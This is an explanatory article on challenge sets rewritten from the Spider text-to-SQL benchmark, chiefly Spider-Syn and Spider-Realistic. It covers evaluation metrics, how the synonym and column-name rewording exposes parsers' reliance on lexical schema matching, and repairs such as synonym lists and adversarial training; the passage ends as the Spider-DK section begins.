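# Rewritten benchmarks as tests of generalisation in text-to-SQL and code-generation models

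## Background: text-to-SQL, its benchmarks and why researchers rewrite them

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a plain-language question about a database into a query in SQL, the standard language for relational databases. A good text-to-SQL system lets people who cannot write SQL work with a database directly. Text-to-SQL is a branch of code generation, in which a model writes a working program from a plain-language description. Researchers measure progress in both with benchmarks, which are published collections of problems with known answers. Leaderboards rank models by headline accuracy, which is a model's overall score on the benchmark as published.

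A model may score high on a benchmark because it has learned how questions relate to programs in general, or because it has learned the habits of the people who wrote the benchmark, which carry over from the training questions to the test questions. To find out which, researchers alter or select items from an existing test (the base benchmark) to probe one suspected weakness, then run the models on the new test (the challenge set). The gap is a model's accuracy on the original items minus its accuracy on their altered versions, in percentage points. Much of this work began with Spider, a text-to-SQL benchmark from 2018. Researchers have since extended the work to HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises, and to SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from software projects.

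### One question and its query

A relational database keeps its data in tables, and the names and structure of those tables and their columns make up its schema. One of Spider's databases describes cars. Cut down to three columns and filled with four invented rows, its table `cars_data` might look like this:

| id | cylinders | horsepower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 88 |
| 2 | 4 | 95 |
| 3 | 6 | 110 |
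| 4 | 8 | 165 |

Among the sample items that Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Spider*, print is the question "What is the number of cars with more than 4 cylinders?" Its gold query, the reference answer that the benchmark counts as correct, is:

`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM cars_data WHERE cylinders > 4`

The `FROM` clause names the table, the `WHERE` clause keeps only the rows that meet a condition, and `COUNT(*)` counts those rows. Cars 3 and 4 meet the condition, so the result is 2.

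To write this query, a model has to work out that "cars" refers to the table `cars_data` and "cylinders" to the column `cylinders`, while "number of" requires a SQL operation and refers to nothing in the schema. Deciding which words refer to which tables, columns or stored values is called schema linking. It is easy here because the question and the schema share words, so a model can rely on lexical matching, which means linking by shared words alone. If the user instead asks for cars "with over 100 hp", the model needs to know that "hp" abbreviates horsepower, because "hp" doesn't appear in the schema.

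Stored values add a further difficulty. *Structure-Grounded Pretraining for Text-to-SQL* (Deng, Awadallah and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a question about total credits in which "History" is an entry in a `department` column. A model that cannot see the tables' contents has to guess from the column names where the word belongs. The paper also points out that several text-to-SQL systems had string matching built in and gave the matches to the model as hints. A test that removes the words a question shares with the database therefore removes information these systems were designed to use.

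### Spider

Most text-to-SQL datasets before Spider covered a single database. GeoQuery, for example, has questions about US geography, and ATIS has questions about flights. Each query typically came with four to ten paraphrases of its question, and researchers split the data by question, so the same query could appear in both the training and the test data. A model could score well by memorising whole queries and picking the right one. WikiSQL, from 2017, had about 80,000 questions and many tables, but its queries were simple and each used only one table.

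Yu and colleagues wanted a test that models could not pass by memorising. Eleven students spent about 1,000 hours writing 10,181 questions and 5,693 distinct SQL queries for 200 databases, which cover 138 domains such as colleges, clubs and government. The average database has about five tables and 28 columns. All the questions about one database go into the same split, so every database in the test set is new to the model. For comparison, the researchers also split the questions at random. TypeSQL got 33.0% right on the random split and 8.2% when the test databases were new. None of the five models tested got above 12.4% on new databases.

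To keep the task manageable, the annotators also avoided vague questions, such as one about the "most popular" class at a university, where popularity could mean ratings or enrolment. They avoided questions that need outside knowledge, even everyday knowledge, such as that an employee who "reports to" John has John as a manager. They replaced abbreviated column names such as `stu_id` with full words, and where several equivalent queries would do, they agreed on one pattern. These choices were reasonable in 2018, when models could barely do the task, but real users ask vague questions and real schemas are full of abbreviations. Several later challenge sets each restore one of these difficulties.

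Spider's data come in three parts: 8,659 training questions (1,659 of them from six older datasets), 1,034 development questions and 2,147 test questions. In the benchmark's early years, Yale did not release the test questions and scored submitted systems itself. Researchers need to see a question and its gold query to reword it, so they turned to the development set. Gan, Chen and Purver (2021) explain in *Exploring Underexplored Limitations of Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Generalization* that their variant has no test set because Spider's was not public. The development questions cover only 20 databases, so most Spider variants use the same 20.

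On the leaderboard of Yale's *Spider 1.0*, the best exact-match score on the test set rose from 27.2% in September 2018 to 81.5% in November 2023. That left little room for improvement, and harder benchmarks have since joined it. *Agentic-SQL Revisited* (2026) treats three benchmarks as the field's main tests: Spider, BIRD (larger and messier databases, with extra background knowledge supplied) and Spider 2.0 (long, multi-step tasks on business data systems). Researchers still use Spider's variants. For example, *Every Step Counts* (2026), which presents a new training method, reports results on three of them.

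### Three ways to score a query

A predicted SQL query can be correct even if it looks different from the reference query, or wrong even if it looks similar. Researchers use three main scores to judge whether a prediction is right.

Exact match (EM) compares the predicted query with the gold query clause by clause. Order within a clause does not matter, so a query that selects the average and then the minimum matches one that selects them in the reverse order. Spider's version ignores values, such as the 4 in `cylinders > 4`. Execution accuracy (EX) is the share of predicted queries that return the same result as the gold query on one database. *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (Zhong, Yu and Klein, 2020) introduced test-suite accuracy (TS), which requires the same result on several versions of the database with different contents.

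The query `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM cars_data WHERE cylinders > 5` shows how they come apart. It is wrong, because it would miss a five-cylinder car. Under EM it counts as correct, since only the value differs. Under EX it also counts as correct, because the small table above happens to contain no five-cylinder car and the result is still 2. Only TS catches the mistake, provided that one of the extra databases includes such a car. Two more predictions fill out the picture:

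| Predicted query | EM | EX | TS | Really correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `SELECT COUNT(*) ... WHERE cylinders > 5` | pass | pass | fail | no |
| `SELECT COUNT(*) ... WHERE horsepower > 100` | fail | pass | fail | no |
| `SELECT COUNT(id) ... WHERE cylinders > 4` | fail | pass | pass | yes |

Zhong and colleagues chose the extra databases for their ability to distinguish the gold query from slightly different ones. For each gold query they generated about 94 "neighbours", copies with one change: a number raised or lowered by one, a different comparison sign, another column, or a missing condition. They filled each schema with random data 1,000 times and kept a database only if the gold query and a neighbour returned different results on it, and no database already kept had distinguished that pair. This left a test suite of 42 databases per query on average. Spider's original databases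 failed to distinguish about 5% of the neighbours from the gold query, and the random databases reduced that to below 1%. The researchers also read 100 predictions that passed the test suite but failed exact match, and all 100 were correct.

The scores stand in a definite order. A query identical to the gold query is always correct, a correct query always passes the test suite, and a query that passes the test suite passes on a single database too, as long as that database is in the suite. True accuracy therefore lies between a strict exact match and TS, with EX higher still. Spider's exact match breaks the lower bound because it ignores values, as the `cylinders > 5` query shows. (When Zhong and colleagues compared TS with exact match, they first put the gold values into the predicted queries, and under that lenient version `cylinders > 5` would pass as well.)

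Across 21 systems submitted to Spider's leaderboard, EX was on average 6.5 points higher than TS, and 11.0 points higher on the hardest questions. Even after Zhong and colleagues fixed a bug in the exact-match script, the metric wrongly failed 2.6% of predictions on average and 8.1% for the worst-affected system. Spider's official repository, *Spider* (2018), lists TS as the official metric from November 2020, though many papers still report the other two. A gap between scores on the original and altered questions is therefore meaningful only if both scores use the same metric.

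### From held-out questions to challenge sets

The usual safeguard against memorisation is a held-out split, a random portion of the data that the model never sees in training. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) explain in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* that this is often not enough, because any systematic gaps left by the people who wrote a dataset also appear in the held-out portion. In SNLI, for example, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in the pairs where it does follow, in either the training or the test data. A model can use that pattern to raise its test score without understanding either sentence.

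Spider's split by database prevents one shortcut of this kind but not others. The students could see the schema while they wrote the questions, and may naturally have borrowed its words. In *Exploring Unexplored Generalization Challenges for Cross-Database Semantic Parsing*, Suhr, Chang and colleagues (2020) found that 72.4% of the questions in the development set name the columns they filter on. A model that depends on lexical matching will do well on a new database as long as the questions there also name the columns. More questions from the same annotators would not expose this dependence.

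A challenge set deliberately breaks such a pattern, and can use two kinds of edit to do it. A meaning-preserving edit leaves the correct program unchanged. "How many cars have over four cylinders?" has the same gold query as the original question, so a model that gets the original right and this version wrong is too sensitive to wording. A meaning-changing edit is a small edit that changes the correct program. "What is the number of cars with at least 4 cylinders?" requires `>= 4`, so a model that still writes `> 4` is not sensitive enough. Both tests are needed because a model that ignored the details of a question would be unaffected by rewording, while a model that treated every new word as a new condition might do well on the small edits but fail on paraphrases.

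The distinction goes back at least to Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. They added one misleading sentence to the end of each paragraph in SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. To write each sentence, they changed key words in the question, invented an answer of the right type, combined the two into a statement and had crowdworkers correct the grammar. One question was which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The original paragraph gives John Elway, and the added sentence was about a Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". The right answer is still Elway, but a model that cannot tell a sentence that resembles the question from one that answers it will switch to Dean. Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the right answer) fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

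That figure somewhat overstates the models' weakness, because the procedure tried up to five added sentences for each paragraph and kept the one that lowered the model's score most. Human readers also lost 13.1 points under those conditions, largely because five tries give a person five chances to make a mistake. Jia and Liang therefore ran a second version that added one random sentence. People lost 3.4 points in that version, while the four models they had studied most closely still lost about 30 to 34 points.

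Gardner and colleagues asked experts, in most cases the people who had built the dataset, to alter test items slightly so that the right answer changed. In one example, they changed a sentence saying that an astronaut followed a normal career "once she was picked" by NASA to say "before she was picked", which reverses the order of events. The experts worked without looking at any model's output, so that the edits would not target one model's quirks. Each original item and its altered versions form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on the set only if it gets every item right.

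They did this for ten datasets. Accuracy fell on all of them, by 4.6 to 25.7 points, and consistency was lower still. A grammatical parser was tested on whether a phrase such as "with great urgency" belongs to the verb or the noun before it. It got 64.7% of the original cases right, but got both the original and the edited case right in only 17.3% of pairs, which suggests that it mostly gave the same answer to both. The researchers took the tests themselves on four of the datasets and their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, so the edited items were not simply much harder. They also noted that failing a contrast set shows that a model has not learned the distinction, but passing does not show that it has, because no one can write every possible edit.

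### Why a change of dataset is not enough

In an earlier test of text-to-SQL generalisation, Suhr and colleagues changed the dataset instead of rewriting the questions. They trained a parser on Spider and WikiSQL, confirmed that it was competitive on Spider, and then ran it on eight older datasets with no further training. They filtered out questions that were unfair to a parser not trained on those datasets, including those whose gold query returned an empty table and those that needed a value not found in the question. The table gives execution accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs. The last column gives the score for returning an empty table every time.

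| Dataset | Filtered questions | All questions | Always empty, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | not filtered | 69.0 | 4.7 |
| GeoQuery | 41.6 | 40.0 | 4.0 |
| IMDB | 24.6 | 33.3 | 13.0 |
| Yelp | 19.8 | 49.2 | 41.4 |
| Academic | 8.2 | 12.1 | 4.1 |
| Restaurants | 3.7 | 45.2 | 51.6 |
| Advising | 2.3 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| ATIS | 0.8 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| Scholar | 0.5 | 6.8 | 9.3 |

Without the filter, the parser appears to score 45.2% on Restaurants, which is worse than it would do by returning nothing. With the filter, it scores 69.0% on Spider but only 41.6% on GeoQuery and 0.8% on ATIS, which shows that a good Spider score did not mean a parser would work on a new database.

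It does not show why, because almost everything changed at once. In GeoQuery, "mississippi" can be a state or a river, and "smallest" refers to population for a city but area for a state. In Advising, a dataset about university courses, "EECS 478" has to be split across two columns, one for the department and one for the number. ATIS has 32 tables, compared with about five in a typical Spider database. In Scholar, a request for papers should return their ID numbers, though titles would seem just as sensible, and a parser could not know this without having seen examples from Scholar.

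Suhr and colleagues tried to separate the causes by reading twenty wrong predictions from each dataset. Of these, 40.0% matched an entity to the wrong column, 31.3% left out a condition, and 28.8% misidentified a name or value. In 26.9%, the parser returned a reasonable column that was not the one the dataset expected. The figures total more than 100% because one prediction could contain several errors, so fixing one would often leave the query wrong. On ATIS, the parser's simplified form of SQL could express only 17.3% of the gold queries, but the score stayed at 0.8% when they removed that restriction, so other problems were also keeping it near zero.

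Gan and colleagues argued that part of the loss was to be expected. They asked five computer science graduate students to write the query for a GeoQuery question, "how many major cities are there?", and none got it right, because in that dataset "major" means a population above 150,000. The mix of queries also differs, with more than 40% of Spider's queries rated medium on its difficulty scale, compared with fewer than 10% of GeoQuery's. A parser could lose points for either reason even if it had no flaw that a better parser would avoid.

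Altering one benchmark avoids most of this, because each altered question has its own original to compare with. Write s for a model's score on an original item (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and s′ for its score on the altered version. Over n pairs,

gap = (100 / n) × Σ (s − s′).

The original and rewritten questions in each pair share the same database and metric, and they share the same gold query if the change preserves meaning. A large schema or an odd convention affects both scores alike, so it cannot by itself produce a gap. If a model counts the cars correctly when the question contains the word "cylinders" and fails when it does not, the missing word is the most likely cause. This inference depends on a sound edit, because a rewording that makes the question ambiguous or inadvertently changes what it asks for will lower even a good model's score.

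Control also limits coverage. A reworded Spider question is still about a small, tidy database with full words for column names, so rewording cannot show how a model handles the 32 tables of ATIS.

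## Questions reworded to avoid the database's own words: Spider-Syn and Spider-Realistic

The challenge sets Spider-Realistic and Spider-Syn test how far parsers rely on lexical matching by removing the schema's names from Spider's questions. Spider-Realistic, from 2020, removes or rephrases column names in 508 of the harder development questions. Spider-Syn, from 2021, replaces table and column names in the questions with synonyms across the whole benchmark. Both keep Spider's databases and gold queries, so only the wording of the questions changes.

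Deng and colleagues, who built Spider-Realistic, measured how often Spider's questions mention column names. Among development questions whose query compares a column with a value, 39.2% name every such column, against 1.8% in Spider-Realistic. Suhr and colleagues reported 72.4% for Spider, but they also counted questions whose query compares no column with a value, which pass automatically because they have no column to name. By their estimate, about 55% of Spider's questions need no value copied into the query. Subtracting that 55% from both the 72.4% and the total leaves 17.4 out of 45, or about 39%, which roughly matches the figure from Deng and colleagues.

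Both counts cover only the columns that a query filters on, not those it returns, sorts by or groups by. The simple text search that produced the 72.4% also misses slight variants of a name.

### How shared words enter a parser

RAT-SQL, the main model in the experiments on both sets, has lexical matching built in. It compares every run of one to five words in the question with every table and column name, and labels each pair an exact match, a partial match or no match (Wang, Shin and colleagues, 2019, *RAT-SQL*). In the paper's example, a question about which model has the largest horsepower among the cars with 4 cylinders, "cylinders" exactly matches the column `cylinders`, and "cars" partially matches the table `cars_data`.

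The labels then affect the network's attention scores, which control how much information each word, table or column takes from each of the others. For items i and j the score is

e = (xᵢ W_Q)(xⱼ W_K + rᵢⱼ)ᵀ / √d.

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are vectors representing the two items, W_Q and W_K are learned matrices, and d is a scaling constant. The vector rᵢⱼ is learned for each label, so an exact match can increase the attention between a word and a column regardless of their meanings. When Wang and colleagues removed the matching labels, exact-match accuracy on the development set fell from 55.1% to 40.4%. Adding another label to the full model, for words that appear as values in a column (such as "France" in a column of countries), raised accuracy to 60.5%.

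Matching by spelling can also mislead a parser on Spider's original questions. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *PROTON*, give the example of a question about the average and maximum capacities of all stadiums. String matching links the word "average" to a column called `average` in the stadium table, although the question only requires calculating an average. For another question, about the maker of a car, string matching picks the column `maker` in one table when the answer is in the column `make` in another.

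### How Spider-Syn was made

In *Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models against Synonym Substitution*, Gan, Chen and colleagues (2021) wanted questions like those a user who had never seen the schema would ask. Four computer science graduate students went through Spider's 7,000 training questions and 1,034 development questions, each starting only after the whole team had approved a trial sample. They replaced only words that refer to tables, columns or stored values, mostly with common words. They kept "id", "age", "name" and "year" because these are already the standard words for what they mean.

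Whether a synonym fits depends on the database, so the students worked on one subject area at a time. "Number" and "code" are not usually synonyms, but a "flight code" is a flight number. "Country" can often replace "nationality", but the students did not use it in a database that has a separate column for the country of birth. They based some choices on the stored data. One `location` column contains only city names, so a user who had not seen the schema would more likely ask about a "city".

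Because the students could choose any suitable synonym, the usual statistics on agreement between annotators would have meant little, so the team held two rounds of review instead. In the first, the students checked one another's substitutions and discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus. In the second, native English speakers did the same. To save time, the students reviewed lists of substitutions without the questions. In the list for a database about the world, "country" became "nation" 35 times and "state" 11 times. A reviewer can spot a bad synonym in such a list but may miss one that fails only in a particular question. In one question that *PROTON* reprints, about how many distinct countries tennis players come from, "countries" became "states", which many readers would take to mean parts of a country.

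In all, the students changed 5,672 questions, usually with a single substitution. They left 161 development questions unchanged. Only 27 of the changes involve stored values, and almost all the others involve the names of tables and columns.

One development question was "Find the type and weight of the youngest pet." In Spider-Syn, "type" becomes "category", and the gold query stays the same:

`SELECT PetType, weight FROM Pets ORDER BY pet_age LIMIT 1`

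The `SELECT` clause lists the columns to return, `ORDER BY` sorts the rows, and `LIMIT 1` keeps only the first. LGESQL, a strong parser from 2021, produced this query for the new question:

`SELECT Pet_age, weight FROM Pets ORDER BY pet_age LIMIT 1`

The query has the right table, order and number of rows, but returns the pet's age instead of its type. The word "category" does not match any name in the schema.

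Some of the substitutions change the meaning of the question. "How many dog pets are raised by female students?" became a question about "puppy pets", but the gold query still counts every pet whose type is `dog`. Gan and colleagues accept this because they claim only that the same query should answer both questions, and the database has a type for dogs but none for puppies. Their argument is reasonable, but a careful system could use the age column in the pets table to count only young dogs, and the scoring would mark its answer wrong. Such cases can hardly affect the published results, because few changes involve stored values and Spider's exact match ignores values. Even a query that searched for the type `puppy` would pass exact match, though it would fail under execution accuracy because it would find no such pets.

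### What the synonyms did to the scores

Gan and colleagues took parsers trained only on Spider's original questions and ran them on both development sets. GNN and IRNet are older parsers. BERT is a Google language model that learned from large amounts of text before being adapted to SQL. Scores are exact-match percentages.

| Parser | Spider | Spider-Syn | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNN | 48.5 | 23.6 | 24.9 |
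| IRNet | 53.2 | 28.4 | 24.8 |
| RAT-SQL | 62.7 | 33.6 | 29.1 |
| RAT-SQL with BERT | 69.7 | 48.2 | 21.5 |

These figures slightly understate the effect because they include 161 questions that were not changed. If the whole loss falls on the 873 changed questions, the gap there is about 34 points for RAT-SQL without BERT and 25 points with it. RAT-SQL loses nearly half of its original score without BERT but less than a third with it, presumably because BERT had already learned from ordinary text that words such as "nation" and "country" are related.

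For RAT-SQL with BERT, the researchers also scored each part of the query separately using F1, which is high only when the prediction contains most of the correct elements and few wrong ones.

| Part of the query | Spider | Spider-Syn | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| `GROUP BY` (how to group rows) | 0.816 | 0.553 | −0.263 |
| `SELECT` (columns to return) | 0.910 | 0.699 | −0.211 |
| `ORDER BY` (how to sort) | 0.831 | 0.768 | −0.063 |
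| `WHERE` (conditions) | 0.772 | 0.715 | −0.057 |
| SQL keywords | 0.897 | 0.876 | −0.021 |
| `AND` and `OR` | 0.979 | 0.977 | −0.002 |

The keyword score, which depends on whether the query uses the right operations, such as sorting or grouping, barely changes. The large losses are in the parts of the query that contain column names. The failure is therefore mainly in schema linking, since the parser usually still produces the right kind of query but puts the wrong columns in it, as in the example of the youngest pet.

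Column choice was already a weak point on the original questions. In the RAT-SQL paper, Wang and colleagues forced the version without BERT to use the correct query structure and left it to choose the tables and columns. Exact-match accuracy rose from 62.7% to only 73.0%. When they also supplied the correct tables and columns, accuracy reached 99.4%.

In the table, `WHERE` lost much less than `SELECT`. Part of the reason may be that Spider's questions often don't name filter columns, so there was less to remove. Another likely reason is that the students left nearly all the stored values in the questions. If a question still contains "France", a parser that can look up stored values can find the country column without its name. Spider-Realistic can be used to check this.

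### Spider-Realistic

Deng and colleagues started from development questions whose query compares a column with a value or uses a column in a clause such as `ORDER BY`. The first author edited all 508 by hand. He removed the column name where the question made sense without it, for example cutting "by age" from a request to list singers "ordered by age from the oldest to the youngest". Elsewhere he rephrased the question, so the stadium "with the highest capacity" became the one "that can accommodate the most people", and pets with a weight greater than 10 became pets "over 10 lbs". He left the names of the columns to be returned, so the set tests filtering, sorting and grouping more than the choice of output columns.

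These edits do more than swap one word for another. A reader has to know that pounds measure weight, which is a small step towards the outside knowledge that Spider-DK tests. The edits also rely on one person's judgement, without the two rounds of review that Spider-Syn had.

The paper mainly tests STRUG, a way to prepare a language model for text-to-SQL. Deng and colleagues used about 120,000 Wikipedia tables, each with a sentence about it, to train BERT to identify which columns the sentence mentions, which words are values, and which column each value belongs to. One version used human-marked links between sentences and table cells, and the other found the links by string matching. The table gives execution accuracy in percent for RAT-SQL with each language model, with and without access to stored values.

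| Language model | Stored values | Spider (1,034 questions) | Spider-Realistic (508 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | no | 69.8 | 52.4 |
| STRUG, links marked by people | no | 73.3 | 57.8 |
| STRUG, automatic links | no | 74.2 | 60.3 |
| BERT | yes | 72.3 | 62.1 |
| STRUG, links marked by people | yes | 75.5 | 65.7 |
| STRUG, automatic links | yes | 74.9 | 65.3 |

Some of the fall between the last two columns may come from harder queries rather than the rewording, because the Spider score covers all 1,034 questions, including simple ones that Deng and colleagues left out of Spider-Realistic. Comparing models within a column avoids this problem. Access to stored values adds 2.5 points to BERT's score on Spider and 9.7 on Spider-Realistic. STRUG with automatic links and no stored values scores 4.4 points above BERT on Spider and 7.9 above it on Spider-Realistic. Both aids help more when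 the questions do not give the column names.

The component scores support the explanation for `WHERE`. For BERT without stored values, the `WHERE` score is 71.7 on Spider and 55.6 on Spider-Realistic, a difference of 16.1 points. With stored values, the difference is 5.0 points. Sorting usually involves no value that could point to the column, and the sorting scores differ by 17 to 19 points with or without stored values. The `SELECT` scores differ by no more than 3 points, as expected, because the editor left the names of the selected columns in the questions.

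STRUG and a rival model, GraPPa, also ranked in the opposite order on Spider-Realistic. On Spider, GraPPa had an exact match of 73.8%, compared with STRUG's best average of 72.7%. On Spider-Realistic, GraPPa reached 59.3% and STRUG 62.2%. Deng and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. GraPPa learns from artificial questions that a program makes by inserting column names directly into templates, so its training repeats the pattern that Spider-Realistic removes.

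### Giving the parser the missing names

If the parser fails because the question and the schema no longer share words, giving it names that do match should restore much of its accuracy. Gan and colleagues tested this with multi-annotation selection (MAS), which gives each table and column a list of alternative names. Before the parser runs, a program searches the question for these alternatives. If it finds one, it replaces the original name in the schema given to the parser. Otherwise, the original name stays. With "category" on the list for `PetType`, the parser would receive a column called "category" for the question about the youngest pet, restoring the exact match. The method needs no further training and works with existing parsers.

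The researchers made one set of lists manually, from the synonyms that the students used in Spider-Syn. They made another automatically, from each name's nearest neighbours in GloVe, a collection of word vectors in which words used in similar contexts are close together. The accuracy of RAT-SQL with BERT on Spider-Syn rose from 48.2% to 62.6% with the manual lists and to 56.0% with the automatic ones. On the original questions, it fell by 2.3 points with the manual lists and 1.0 point with the automatic ones, perhaps because an alternative name sometimes occurs in a question for some other reason.

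Restoring the shared words, with no change to the parser, raised accuracy to 62.6%. This recovered 14.4 of the 21.5 lost points, which is good evidence that the missing words caused most of the loss. GNN and IRNet also improved with the manual lists, even without BERT, reaching 38.2% and 39.3%.

The 62.6% figure greatly overstates how well the method would work for real users, because the manual lists contain the same synonyms that the test uses. Gan and colleagues call this an ideal case. A real user may choose a word that isn't on the lists, and the parser would then have the same trouble as before matching it to the database's own words.

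### Training on synonyms

Another remedy is to train the parser on questions that contain synonyms. RAT-SQL with BERT reached 59.9% on Spider-Syn when trained on the Spider-Syn training questions, and 58.0% when trained on those and the original questions. This is a fairer test than the manual lists because the development databases are new to the parser. The parser still has some help, since 52 (35%) of the replaced words and phrases in the development set also occur in the training set.

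Writing synonyms by hand for thousands of questions is slow, so the researchers also used programs. In adversarial training, a program repeatedly looks for changes that make the current model fail, adds the altered questions to the training data and retrains the model. Their main tool was BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to propose replacement words that fit the whole sentence. They allowed it to replace only words for tables, columns and stored values, not the reserved words.

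A word can be ambiguous even in a full sentence. In a question about the heads of departments, for example, BERT-Attack might suggest replacements for "head" that fit the body part. The researchers therefore supplied a few other questions on the same subject that contained the word, which made the intended meaning clearer. After training on the resulting questions, the parser scored 58.5% on Spider-Syn, almost as high as after training on the students' synonyms, and lost only 1.0 point on Spider.

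The same procedure with GloVe made the parser much less accurate. It scored 27.7% on Spider-Syn, about 20 points below its score with no repair, and fell from 69.7% to 48.7% on the original questions. GloVe gives a word the same neighbours in every sentence. It turned "Which courses are taught on days MTW?" into "Which trajectory are taught on jour MTW?". For the same question, BERT-Attack suggested "classes" and "times", and the students replaced "courses" with "curriculum".

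Gan and colleagues conjecture that the damage comes from inconsistent training examples. BERT's vector for a word depends on the sentence around it. In the sentence with "trajectory", the closest name in the schema changes from `courses` to `grade conversion`, but the gold query still uses `courses`. Other GloVe replacements, such as "telephones" for "phone", are harmless. Choosing the closest name is therefore correct for some training questions and wrong for others, which could keep the parser from learning a consistent rule.

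### Worst-case attacks

The students who wrote Spider-Syn were not trying to defeat any particular model, so Gan and colleagues also altered the development questions with two attack procedures, GloVe and BERT-Attack, targeting RAT-SQL with BERT. They then tested each repair on the two resulting sets. Scores are exact match in percent, and every row uses RAT-SQL with BERT.

| Repair | Spider | Spider-Syn | GloVe attack | BERT attack |
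|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7 | 48.2 | 38.0 | 48.8 |
| Manual lists of names | 67.4 | 62.6 | 34.2 | 44.5 |
| Automatic lists of names | 68.7 | 56.0 | 61.2 | 52.5 |
| Training on Spider-Syn | 67.8 | 59.9 | 49.6 | 54.9 |
| Training on BERT-Attack questions | 68.7 | 58.5 | 55.7 | 59.2 |
| Training on GloVe questions | 48.7 | 27.7 | 29.7 | 33.8 |

The manual lists are the best repair on Spider-Syn, but they score lower than no repair on both attacks, which draw their synonyms from other sources. The automatic lists similarly do best on the GloVe attack, because both the lists and the attack take their synonyms from GloVe. A repair looks strongest on tests whose synonyms it already includes, so a result on a single challenge set can reflect this overlap more than the parser's ability.

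Training on BERT-Attack questions gave the most robust results across the three altered sets, with a lowest score of 55.7%. Combining this training with the automatic lists gave 59.6% on Spider-Syn, 62.4% on the GloVe attack, 58.0% on the BERT attack and 67.5% on the original questions.

The unrepaired parser did about as badly on Spider-Syn, where people trying to write natural questions chose ordinary synonyms, as on the BERT attack, where a program chose words to target this particular model. It did worse on the GloVe attack, but some of those questions are barely English, and a parser probably shouldn't be expected to answer a question about which "trajectory" takes place on a certain "jour".

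### Taking the matching out

All these repairs keep the string matching in RAT-SQL. Gan, Chen and Purver (2023), in *Re-appraising the Schema Linking for Text-to-SQL*, removed it and retrained the parser. This tests the shortcut directly, because a parser that scores higher on reworded questions without a feature must have been relying on that feature too much. GAP in the table is a language model with extra training for text-to-SQL. Scores are exact match in percent.

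| Version of RAT-SQL | Spider, with matching | Spider, without | Spider-Syn, with matching | Spider-Syn, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, original design | 62.7 | 51.9 | 33.9 | 39.1 |
| GloVe, one shared encoder | 62.2 | 58.4 | 32.1 | 42.6 |
| BERT | 69.7 | 69.3 | 48.2 | 52.7 |
| GAP | 71.8 | 71.7 | 54.6 | 58.7 |
| BERT, synonyms in training | 68.1 | 69.7 | 58.0 | 60.4 |

Every version did better on Spider-Syn without the matching. With BERT, the matching raised accuracy by 0.4 points on Spider but lowered it by 4.5 points on Spider-Syn, so researchers who tested only on Spider had a small reason to keep it.

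The original design without BERT lost 10.8 points on Spider, which fits the earlier finding that the feature was essential. Gan and colleagues trace much of that loss to RAT-SQL's use of separate encoders, the parts of the network that turn text into vectors, for the question, the table names and the column names. The word "singer" in a question and a table called `singer` could therefore start with unrelated vectors, and string matching made up for this. When the researchers used one encoder for all three, the loss shrank to 3.8 points.

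But string matching explains only part of the problem. Without it, RAT-SQL with BERT still has a gap of 16.6 points, compared with 21.5 before. An earlier experiment suggests that BERT can learn to connect identical words on its own. In *DuoRAT*, Scholak, Li and colleagues (2020) rebuilt RAT-SQL and switched off name matching, and exact match on Spider fell only from 69.9% to 68.6%. When they prevented BERT from relating the question to the schema in either direction, removing name matching lowered the score by 4.8 points. BERT had evidently been matching names itself by reading the question and the schema together. We can't tell from a Spider score whether it matched them by spelling or by meaning, because in most of the questions both lead to the same column.

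Misspelled schema names give some further evidence. When the 2023 team added a stray letter to the end of the longer names, RAT-SQL with BERT scored 54.8% with string matching and 66.2% without. BERT can often split such a name into the correct word and the extra letter. It usually cannot when the letter is inside the word, and the scores fell to 30.9% with matching and 32.3% without. The parser therefore depended heavily on recognising the exact word, even without string matching.

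### Links from meaning

A better way to link words would use what a language model knows about meaning. In *PROTON*, Wang and colleagues hide one question word at a time and measure how much the language model's vector for each table or column changes. The strength of the link between question word q and schema item s is

f(q, s) = distance(vector of s with q hidden, vector of s with q visible).

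If hiding "category" greatly changes the vector for `PetType`, the word and the column are probably related. The method rescales the distances, keeps links above a threshold and gives them to the parser alongside the string matches. It needs no synonym list or extra labelled data. With these links, LGESQL returned the right columns for the youngest pet.

The benefit depended on the language model. RAT-SQL with GraPPa rose from 49.1% to 62.6% on Spider-Syn, and its gap fell from 22.1 to 10.5 points. LGESQL with ELECTRA, a newer language model, rose only from 64.6% to 65.6%, and its gap stayed at 10.7 points because its Spider score rose by the same amount. With RoBERTa instead, LGESQL had a gap of 17.6 points before any repair. The choice of language model alone could therefore matter about as much as a method designed to deal with synonyms.

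Later systems use large language models for more of the linking. *Solid-SQL* (2024) uses one to rewrite the training questions with new sentence structures and synonyms, such as "musician" for "singer", and then trains a separate model to choose the tables and columns. This resembles the earlier training on synonyms, except that a model writes the questions and there is no search for the most damaging changes. *DeepEye-SQL* (2025) finds the relevant tables and columns in three ways. A language model picks them directly, the model also drafts a query from which a program extracts the ones used, and a search of the stored values can find a column that the user never names.

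## Questions that need rarely seen knowledge: Spider-DK

Spider-DK, a benchmark from 2021, tests whether text-to-SQL parsers can fill in knowledge that users often leave unstated because they assume everybody has it. DK stands for domain knowledge, where a domain is a field such as geography or universities. For example, someone who asks an animal shelter's database for the average age of "abandoned dogs" expects the system to infer that the column `abandoned_y`, which contains only ones and zeros, uses 1 for abandoned dogs.

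Gan and colleagues, who built Spider-DK, argue that parsers fail on questions that need knowledge found only rarely in Spider's training questions, even when they answer those training questions correctly. If so, a parser can fit a training question without learning the fact its answer depends on.

### Knowledge that a parser has had the chance to learn

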